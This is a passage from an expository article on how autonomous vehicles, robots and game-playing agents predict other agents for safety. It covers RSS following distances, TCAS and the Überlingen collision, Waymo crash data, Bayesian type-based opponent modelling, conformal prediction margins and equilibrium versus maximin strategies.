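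The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes hard. The follower takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the leader brakes at a rate of at most B. If v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

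or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before responding and reaches 22 m/s, then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or nearly three seconds of driving at 20 m/s. If the leader could stop instantly, the follower would need a gap of 81.5 metres.

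RSS also prescribes what the follower must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it stops. Since d is long enough for exactly this response, the follower doesn't hit the leader during the dangerous period, and the next such period can begin only from a safe gap. By induction, it never hits the leader. A car with several others around it determines its response to each one separately and follows the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the absence of collisions along the lane with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, then translated the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

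The proof cannot establish that real leaders brake at no more than 8 m/s². If one brakes at 10 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 61.5 metres. With a gap of only 56.5 metres, in the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming a higher braking limit B makes such failures rarer but lengthens every gap on the road. At the extreme, the follower must treat every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what any driver, human or robotic, is entitled to assume about the others.

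The following distance requires only that the leader not brake too hard or reverse. For two cars facing each other on one lane, as at the bridge, RSS adds both stopping distances. With the same numbers, that makes 81.5 metres for each car, or 163 metres in all, which is enough only if both drivers brake.

If everyone followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no accidents. For a single car among ordinary drivers, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, so its passengers could still be hurt if another driver hits it.

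### Agreeing on what is reasonable to expect

IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, partly addresses the problem of choosing the boundary. For a set of common driving scenarios, it requires developers of safety models to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern kinematic properties, such as speed and acceleration, of pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and both human-driven and computer-driven vehicles. The leader's hardest braking, B, is one such property.

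IEEE 3321, a companion document (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for these quantities that suit the situation, update them as a scenario unfolds, and validate the choice. Two manufacturers could therefore consider the same assumptions but choose different values of B and follow at different distances. According to IEEE's working-group page, complying with the companion document does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

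### Widening the prediction when a person behaves unexpectedly

Fixed values are the same for a driver who has behaved predictably for the last ten minutes and for one who is weaving across the road. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) makes the predicted region depend on how well the other agent has been fitting the model. The robot is a small quadcopter that has to fly through a room where a person is walking. In its model, the person is heading for a known goal and chooses each step u with probability proportional to e^(βQ(u)), where Q(u) is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal that begins with u. The person nearly always takes the most direct step if β is large, and every step is equally likely if β is zero. Economists and cognitive scientists usually interpret β as a measure of the person's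 rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model.

Suppose the person can step straight towards the goal or sideways, and stepping sideways makes the path half a metre longer. With β = 10 the model gives the sideways step a probability of 0.7%, and with β = 0.05 a probability of 49%. A robot that assigns equal probability to the two values therefore predicts a sideways step with probability 25%. If the person then steps sideways, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the low value to 99% and that of another sideways step to 49%, so the robot's forecast becomes much wider. The actual system weighs about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations, so its confidence can recover.

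The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It accounts for the quadcopter's own errors with a precomputed worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal. They compared a robot using the adaptive method with robots whose β was fixed at 10 or 0.05. When the person walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When the person had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When the person headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot arrived several seconds sooner.

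The 1% applies to each moment of the flight, and the planner uses the riskiest single moment as its estimate for the whole path. Ten independent moments at 1% each would give a 9.6% chance of a collision. The moments are not independent, because a person's position changes smoothly, but the estimate can still be too low, though never too high. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that it is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot, and the people in the recordings couldn't react to it. Even at its least confident, the robot predicts random steps, which is a narrower forecast than the full reachable set. The 1% would not hold if someone deliberately walked towards the quadcopter.

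### Überlingen: when only one side follows the rule

Airliners have long carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), whose protection, like the head-on distance in RSS, depends on both vehicles involved. Each aircraft's unit detects the transponders of other aircraft nearby. If two aircraft get too close, each unit gives its crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

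On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on converging courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes what followed. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots responded within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and, as Learmount recounts, ignored a second advisory that called for a faster climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first advisory, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

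Obeying a coordinated rule can be worse than ignoring it if the other party does not obey. The Boeing's crew did what the rule required and died as a result. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below them.

TCAS works only if pilots always follow its advisories, even against a controller's instruction. The BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, considered clear procedures for crews an essential prerequisite, but it found that the regulations in force were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew did not simply break the rules, because they were obeying the controller, as pilots normally must. An agent that relies on others to follow the rules therefore also needs to know which rule they will follow when two conflict.

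### The safety records of driverless cars

One collision shows how a guarantee can fail but not how often. Driverless cars provide far more data. By June 2026, the cars of Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which works out at about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction varies with the type of crash:

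| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes fell much less than other types and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The company's totals don't show how often its car hit someone and how often someone hit its car. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, did separate the two. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of incidents up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and whether the driverless car was the main contributor. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's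 rate of such reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Auto Service World reports that the Waymo was the striking vehicle in about 14% of the reportable crashes and the likely main contributor in a similar share, so other road users were more likely to have caused most of the rest.

A car controls the gap in front of it and can make rear-ending someone very unlikely, but the driver behind controls the gap behind it. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, though it is harder to tell why. Waymo's cars may brake more gently, or the comparison may be slightly off because Teoh and colleagues could not match the time of day with the data on human drivers.

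The judgements about cause also rely on the companies' own descriptions. The sample is small, with 64 reportable driverless crashes according to Carrier Management (2026). Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Only Waymo published mileage that allowed a comparison, so the study could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. According to Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

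Within those limits, the records are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but much weaker evidence for a guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles, roughly 110 times what Waymo has driven. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's 271 million miles would rule out, with 95% confidence, only fatal accident rates above about one in three million hours. The researchers also argue that the count should restart whenever the planning software changes, because nobody can know whether the new version has introduced a new way to fail.

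Driving more miles would not show whether the assumptions about others are true. A car may have avoided crashes because the cars ahead never braked harder than 8 m/s², or because they sometimes did and it happened to have enough room. A crash in which a speeding driver hits a car that followed the rules would not refute RSS either, because RSS does not guarantee that such crashes won't happen. Testing the braking assumption would require counting how often cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s², including the times when nobody gets hurt, which crash reports leave out.

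## Predicting others from how they have behaved

An agent that assumes statistical regularity treats others' past behaviour as data and expects the same pattern to continue. For example, it could record how hard the cars ahead brake and use that record to forecast the next car's braking.

Predicting agents from their past behaviour is often reasonable, because most agents are neither adversaries nor perfect reasoners. The driver at the far end of the bridge will probably do what drivers there usually do, rather than try to cause a crash or compute an equilibrium. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) recounts how researchers working on games such as chess noticed that real players have cognitive biases and a limited capacity to calculate, and that a program that accounted for these limits could do better than minimax play.

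Predicting opponents from their past play can greatly increase winnings. For *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) generated 100 random opponents with fixed strategies and ran 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each, with a $1 ante. The best equilibrium strategy against each opponent won $0.173 per hand on average. Programs that learned from earlier hands ended up winning between $0.537 and $0.573, and a program with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have won $0.576.

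### What a model of another agent assumes

Albrecht and Stone sort the existing methods into seven families:

| Method | What the model predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | The probabilities of the agent's actions, learned from scratch | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | The same, from a list of candidate policies | Can fail if the list is wrong |
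| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Hard to update during an encounter |
| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and some of its next steps | Usually assumes the agent doesn't know it has an observer |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating the agent's own reasoning | Expensive, and assumes the agent is rational |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of the agent's beliefs and preferences | Copes badly with long sequences of decisions |
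| Group modelling | The joint actions or plans of a team | Very complex, because members depend on each other |

The simplest form of policy reconstruction is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. The agent counts how often the other agent has taken each action and uses those frequencies as its forecast. Suppose a car at the bridge waits twice, then crosses, and repeats this forever. The forecast will settle at a two-thirds chance of waiting, because the counts ignore the order of the actions. A model that bases its forecast on the car's last two actions will soon predict every move.

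Conditioning on more history makes a model more capable, but it also needs more data. If there are two possible actions and a forecast depends on the last ten, the model needs a separate set of frequencies for each of up to 1,024 histories, most of which the agent may see rarely or never. If the model conditions on the wrong part of the history, its predictions can be very unreliable.

A modeller also has to decide whether the other agent can change its behaviour and whether several agents choose independently. Most modellers make the simpler assumption in both cases. Of the 29 entries in Albrecht and Stone's overview of policy reconstruction, only three allow the modelled agent to change, and all 29 assume that agents choose independently. But any agent that learns can change its behaviour, and players on a football team with a plan don't choose independently.

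### Two types at the bridge

An agent that meets a stranger has no time to learn a policy from scratch. In type-based reasoning, it starts with a list of types, which are policies the other agent may be following. An expert may write the list, or a program may extract it from old records. The agent gives each type a prior probability. After each observed action, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the probability that type gave to the action, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

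Suppose there are two types of car at the bridge. A patient car waits with probability 0.9 in every encounter, and a pushy one with probability 0.3. The agent initially considers the two types equally likely, then sees the same car wait twice. Two waits have probability 0.9² = 0.81 under the patient type and 0.3² = 0.09 under the pushy type, so the agent's belief in the patient type rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. The predicted chance that the car waits next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

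| Waits observed | Belief in the patient type | Chance that the car waits | Expected payoff of crossing | Expected payoff of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −2.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Very many | nearly 1 | nearly 0.90 | nearly 1.70 | nearly −0.90 |

An agent that maximises its expected payoff would cross after a single wait. After two waits, crossing is clearly better, but the chance of a collision is still 16%, so an agent with a 5% cap on collisions per crossing has to keep waiting. It will never be able to cross, because even the patient type crosses one time in ten. More observations remove the agent's uncertainty about which type it faces, but that type's behaviour is still random.

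Beliefs can also fall quickly. If the car crosses in the third encounter, the belief in the patient type drops from 0.9 to 0.56 and the predicted chance of waiting to 0.64, which is low enough for the payoff maximiser to go back to waiting.

### When the true policy is not on the list

Now suppose that the car really waits with probability 0.7, which matches neither type. After 100 encounters, the agent has seen about 70 waits and 30 crossings. This record is about 110 million times more likely under the patient type than under the pushy one, so the agent is practically certain that the car waits nine times in ten. It crosses, expecting a collision in 10% of cases, but collisions occur in 30%. Waiting would have been better even without a cap, since at q = 0.7 crossing is worth −0.9 and waiting −0.7.

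The extra data made the agent more confident but no more accurate. Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other, so a type that predicts badly can still get nearly all the probability if the others predict worse. Albrecht and Stone note that, as a result, the agent cannot tell from its beliefs whether every type on the list is wrong. It can find out by counting how often the other car waits. A patient car should wait in about 90 of 100 encounters, give or take 3, so a car that waited in only 70 does not fit that type.

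Adding a few more types may not help. Ganzfried gives an example from rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each action a third of the time. The agent has three candidate strategies, and an equal mixture of them matches the opponent's strategy exactly. Yet after enough rounds, the agent becomes certain that the opponent is using one particular candidate, which plays rock 20% of the time and paper and scissors 40% each. This candidate gives a record with equal numbers of each action a slightly higher probability than the other two do, and that advantage grows over many rounds.

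Ganzfried instead searches the whole space of strategies for the one that best fits the observations and the prior. For two-player games with hidden information, such as poker, this is a convex optimisation problem, so an algorithm can find the best answer without getting stuck on a merely good one. Ganzfried proves that the estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy doesn't change and the agent's observations are informative enough. In poker they may not be, because a player who folds doesn't show the card. An agent that always plays its best response to its current model may never see the hands that would correct the model, so it also has to try other strategies.

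In the Kuhn poker experiment, this method earned the $0.573 per hand, while an older method, which spread probability over ten sampled strategies, earned $0.557. The older method's model never converges to the truth, but this cost it less than two cents a hand because the opponents came from the same distribution as its samples. The loss could have been larger against an opponent unlike any of the samples.

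At the bridge, the agent can apply the same idea by replacing the two types with every waiting probability from 0 to 1. If all of these start out equally likely, after the car waits in 70 of 100 encounters the agent predicts another wait with probability 71/102, or about 0.70. This model still assumes that the car's choices don't depend on the history, so it would miss the pattern of the car that waits twice and then crosses.

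### When beliefs about types become correct

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, determined what an agent can expect when the true policy is on its list. They extended a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If the other agent follows one policy throughout, and the agent gives every type on the list a positive prior probability, then its predictions eventually become correct. More exactly, for any ε > 0 there is a time after which the true probability of every possible future is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the probability that the agent gives it. The policy may depend on the entire history, so it can even be a learning algorithm, provided that this very algorithm is on the list. (How realistic that is for agents that learn about each other is a separate dispute, over what game theorists call a grain of truth.)

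An agent can predict another agent's behaviour correctly without knowing its type. In one of the paper's examples, both types cooperate as long as the agent does. When it doesn't, they may turn hostile permanently, one type with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once that happens, the two types behave identically, so the agent's forecasts are correct even though it gets no more evidence about which type it provoked.

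The theorem no longer applies if the type can change between encounters. Suppose two people share the oncoming car, and one always waits while the other always crosses. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type is incompatible with one of them, so Bayes' rule gives both types a probability of zero and the agent has no forecast. Albrecht and colleagues consider an alternative that adds the probabilities of the observed actions under each type instead of multiplying them. In this example, the agent then correctly learns how often each person drives.

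But adding also causes errors. If a car always waits, and the candidates are "always waits" and "waits half the time", the agent's belief in the correct type settles at two-thirds, however many waits it sees. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the method finds the right probabilities if, in the long run, the types stop choosing at random and no two of them choose the same action. The patient and pushy cars meet neither condition. With several other agents, the method can also miss that their types are correlated, for instance that two cars never do the same thing. A version that tracks every combination of types solves this, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

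Albrecht and colleagues ran experiments with 78 two-player games and gave the agent ten types, one of which was always correct. The agent often identified the correct type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Its prior beliefs still had a significant effect on its earnings much later, because they determined its first moves, which influenced how the other player later behaved.

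In practice, nobody can guarantee that the right type is on the list, but there are two partial answers. Barrett and colleagues found in 2011 that an agent in a simulated pursuit game could do well without the true types if it knew sufficiently similar ones. An agent can also check the favoured type against the data, as with the count of 70 waits above. Albrecht and colleagues developed a test that does this automatically during the encounter and can combine several statistics of the other agent's behaviour. If the test rejects a type, the agent at least knows to stop relying on that type's forecasts.

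### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction does without a list of policies. It takes any predictor, however crude, and uses the predictor's past errors to build a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. To apply it to motion planning, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Collect recordings of how other agents moved, and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
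2. Train a predictor on the training set.
3. Run the predictor on each of the K calibration recordings and measure its error.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure probability δ. The margin C is the p-th smallest error, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Have the agent plan around the predicted positions, keeping an extra distance C from each.

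At the bridge, the agent needs 5.5 seconds to cross and can predict when the oncoming car will arrive. The error is the number of seconds a car arrived before its predicted time. Suppose that for 19 past cars the three largest errors were 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 seconds. With δ = 0.1, p is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 1.2 seconds. The agent crosses only if it predicts that the car is at least 6.7 seconds away.

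The proof is short. If all orderings of the 19 old errors and the new one are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth. It is therefore among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. This probability doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor, but a poor predictor will have large errors and so give a wide margin.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the past cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but recordings from quiet Sunday mornings are not exchangeable with a new car in Monday's rush hour. Successive moments of a single walk are not exchangeable either, so engineers count a whole walk as one case.

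A smaller δ needs more data. For δ = 0.01, the rule requires the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite and the agent never crosses. A finite margin requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is 99 past cases for a 1% risk and far more for the rare failures that matter most in traffic.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use this method in a robot planner. The robot has to stay safe for T time steps, so they allow a failure probability of δ/T at each step, which keeps the total at or below δ. The robot replans at every step with new predictions. They prove that it keeps its required distance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the planner finds a permissible path at every step and the robot's movements don't change how the pedestrians behave.

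They tested it in two simulations with δ = 0.05. In one, a robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps. The margins calculated at the start held for all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%, above the guaranteed 95%. The margins were this wide partly because dividing δ by 20 sets each one at nearly the largest error, here the fifth largest of 2,000. The average cost of the robot's path was 367 when it replanned along the way and 414 when it kept its original plan.

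In the other simulation, a car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. This is consistent with the guarantee of at most 5%, but the planner was not quite the one in the theorem. Each run lasted 60 steps, while the margins allowed for only 30 because calibration data were scarce. Lindemann and colleagues also used the smallest of several possible margins and let the planner violate its constraints slightly when it could not otherwise find a path. In both simulations the pedestrians followed recorded walks, so the assumption that they would not react to the vehicle was true by construction.

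### What the 90% refers to

The 90% at the bridge is an average over everything random, including which 19 cars came past during calibration. An agent has only one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average guarantee doesn't ensure a success rate close to the target with that particular set.

For continuous errors, this success rate follows exactly a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − m and m, where m is (K + 1)δ rounded down, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in a survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. For 19 cars and δ = 0.1, the parameters are 18 and 2. The average success rate is 0.9, as guaranteed, but there is a 42% chance that the agent's margin works less than 90% of the time and an 8% chance that it works less than 80% of the time.

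To get a promise about the calibration set it actually has, the agent can use a wider margin. It chooses a second probability β for the risk of an unlucky set and replaces the level 1 − δ with

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

With K = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the level rises from 90% to 93.9%, and the margin becomes the 940th smallest error instead of the 901st. The agent can then be at least 95% confident that its margin will hold in at least 90% of new cases. With only 19 cars, the formula gives a level above 100%, so no finite margin can give this guarantee. The survey also describes refinements that need less data.

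Even this guarantee is an average over new cases, and the agent doesn't act in all of them. Suppose that half the cars are near and half are far away, and that the margin holds for 99% of the near ones and 81% of the far ones. The average is 90%, but the agent crosses only in front of the far cars, so the margin fails in 19% of the cases where it crosses. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), a guarantee that holds separately for every possible new case is impossible. If there are only a few categories, such as near and far, an engineer can calibrate each one separately. The agent at the bridge should use separate calibration, because its cap applies to the times it crosses.

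### When conditions change

Calibration data go out of date when traffic gets denser, fog comes in or local habits change. If an engineer knows how large the change can be, a wider margin can cover it. Suppose each car's error may grow by up to 0.5 seconds in rush hour. Adding 0.5 seconds to the 1.2-second margin restores the 90% guarantee, and the agent now needs a predicted gap of 7.2 seconds. Robust conformal prediction generalises this by choosing a margin that works for every distribution of errors within a distance r of the old one.

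A large r gives a margin so wide that the agent hardly moves. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) narrow the margin by first adjusting the calibration data to the conditions. The agent measures something it can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on recordings from various conditions then produces synthetic errors for the measured value. The agent calculates its margin from these errors and widens it only enough to cover the difference between the synthetic and real errors.

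The experiment used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and a safety target of 90%. Rahaman and colleagues made the obstacles slightly faster and moved their destinations sideways, by different amounts in ten environments. They trained the generative model on five environments and tested it on the other five. When the agent planned only once, the 2022 method with its fixed calibration data failed frequently. Synthetic data without the extra widening also led to safety violations. With the widening, the agent stayed almost perfectly safe and met the target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even for the methods whose margins no longer held.

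The experiment always had two obstacles, so it doesn't show that the method copes with a denser crowd, although traffic density is one of the paper's motivating examples. The guarantee also depends on r, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions on record, so r is a guess when the situation is unlike any on record.

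An agent can also adjust its margin as it goes, without estimating r. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) do this in *CoCoNav*, a system for robots in crowds. The robot widens its margin when pedestrians stray outside it and narrows it when they stay inside. It plans a path treating the margins as preferences, then checks that path against them as strict limits. If the path fails, it checks alternatives such as slowing down or standing still. If those fail too, it brakes and records that it had no certified action.

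This avoids the planner's problem of finding no permissible path, but the guarantee is weaker. Over a long run, the share of moments at which the robot is too close to someone is at most the sum of δ, the share at which it overlooked a pedestrian or had no certified action, and a remainder that shrinks very slowly. If a tuning constant in the formula is 1, the remainder is still 0.17 after 10,000 steps. Because the guarantee covers only a long-run average, the robot can fail several times in a row at the worst moment if it does well for long enough afterwards. Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, where it balanced safety and speed well compared with competing methods.

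All of these methods assume that something other than the agent causes the change. But the agent's own policy can cause it, as when a pedestrian steps back because the car accelerates. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this case every new plan can invalidate the data it was based on.

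## Assuming the others pursue known goals

An agent that knows what the others want can forecast their behaviour even when it has no record of what they did before, or when conditions have changed since. Suppose the county installs a camera at the bridge and fines both drivers whenever they enter at the same time. Recordings of earlier traffic are now out of date, but the agent can expect more drivers to wait from the first day, because drivers dislike fines.

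The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies incentives for a similar reason. Today's AI models are less capable than the systems researchers want to predict, so AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* supplements extrapolation from current models with calculations of what agents would do in equilibrium, first with unlimited computing power and then with limited computing power. The agenda leaves open which kind of equilibrium suits AI systems, especially if they can make credible commitments.

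An agent can predict the others' actions from their goals only if they choose actions that serve those goals. Most methods also require the others to hold particular beliefs about each other. The first method below makes the weakest assumptions.

### Dominant and dominated strategies

In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder, and the highest bid from anyone else is h. If she bids $100, she wins whenever h is lower and pays h. Bidding $120 instead changes the result only when h is between $100 and $120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding $80 changes it only when h is between $80 and $100, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. A bid of $100 is therefore never worse than any other bid and sometimes better, whatever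 the others do. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy.

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an agent that knows how much a bidder values a painting can predict her bid without knowing what she thinks of the other bidders. It still has to assume that she understands the rules and isn't colluding with anyone.

Most games have no dominant strategy, but many have dominated ones, which a rational player would never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann chooses a row and Bob a column. These are their payoffs:

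| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays x** | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays y** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays z** | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |

Column l gives Bob a higher payoff than r in every row, so a rational Bob never plays r. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she can rule out r. In the remaining columns, x and y both give her a higher payoff than z, so she won't play z. Neither player can eliminate anything further, which leaves four of the nine outcomes.

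Each extra round of elimination needs another layer of belief. Ann believes that Bob is rational, Bob believes that she believes this, Ann believes that he believes that she does, and so on. When all these layers hold, the players have common belief in rationality. If they are also rational, they play only strategies that survive every round.

Ann can use this to get a better guarantee. If she assumes nothing about Bob, her security level is 16/11, or about 1.45, which she achieves by playing x, y and z with probabilities 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. If she rules out r, she can choose between x and y by tossing a coin and secure 2. But if Bob plays r after all, the coin toss earns her only 0.5.

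These predictions also depend on assuming the right goals. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) describes a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into $40, which he can share equally or keep. If Bob wants only money, he will keep it all, so Alice should not invest. Experiments have not confirmed this prediction. Bob may also want to be fair or to be thought well of, and the dollar amounts don't account for those goals.

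### The mixed equilibrium of the bridge game

Eliminating dominated actions rules out nothing at the bridge. Crossing is best if the other car waits, and waiting is best if it crosses, so neither action is dominated. A sharper prediction requires assuming an equilibrium, which players may fail to reach even with common belief in rationality.

The agent also needs to know the other car's payoffs, which are not in the bridge table. Suppose both cars have the same payoffs. If both choose at random in equilibrium, each must be indifferent between crossing and waiting, since otherwise it would take the better action. The agent is indifferent when the other car waits with probability 5/7, so the other car must cross with probability 2/7. By symmetry, the agent must also cross with probability 2/7. They then collide in 4/49 of encounters, or about 8%, and both wait in about half.

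With the camera, a fine worth 10 points to each driver would lower the payoff of a collision to −20. Each car would then cross with probability 1/6 instead of 2/7.

Without the fine, the equilibrium is worth −5/7 to the agent, exactly its security level. The maximin strategy, crossing with probability 1/14, earns the same amount, but the two strategies do very differently when the other car departs from the equilibrium:

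| The agent's strategy | Other always waits | Other crosses with probability 2/7 | Other always crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium (crosses with probability 2/7)** | 1/7 | −5/7 | −20/7 |
| **Maximin (crosses with probability 1/14)** | −5/7 | −5/7 | −5/7 |

If the other car is certain to cross, the equilibrium strategy loses 2/7 × 10 = 20/7, or about 2.86 per encounter, which is four times the maximin strategy's loss. If the other car is certain to wait, the equilibrium strategy's expected payoff is 6/7 higher than the maximin strategy's. If the other car plays its own equilibrium strategy, the agent's two strategies have the same expected payoff.

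Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if its equilibrium strategies give each player no more than its maximin strategy guarantees, and thought rational players should then use maximin. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) discusses a game equivalent to one in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972). Its only equilibrium gives one player 3 and the other 4, the same amounts their maximin strategies guarantee. If the first player uses the equilibrium strategy and the second deviates, the first player's expected payoff can fall to 2. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such games.

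Ismail weakens the case for maximin by giving each player one extra action. A player who takes it gets 0 whatever the other player does, and a player who takes an old action when the other takes the extra one loses a tiny amount ε. The extra action is now each player's maximin strategy, so two maximin players get 0 each. The old equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 4, still exists. A maximin player therefore gives up a payoff of 3 or 4 to avoid losing ε, even though the other player could cause that loss only by giving up a good payoff too.

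Experiments support neither side. Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two such games in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, and neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. In another experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, people chose the probabilities of their actions themselves, and their choices differed greatly from both predictions. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices well. In this model, players make mistakes, but they are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, and everyone allows for the others' mistakes.

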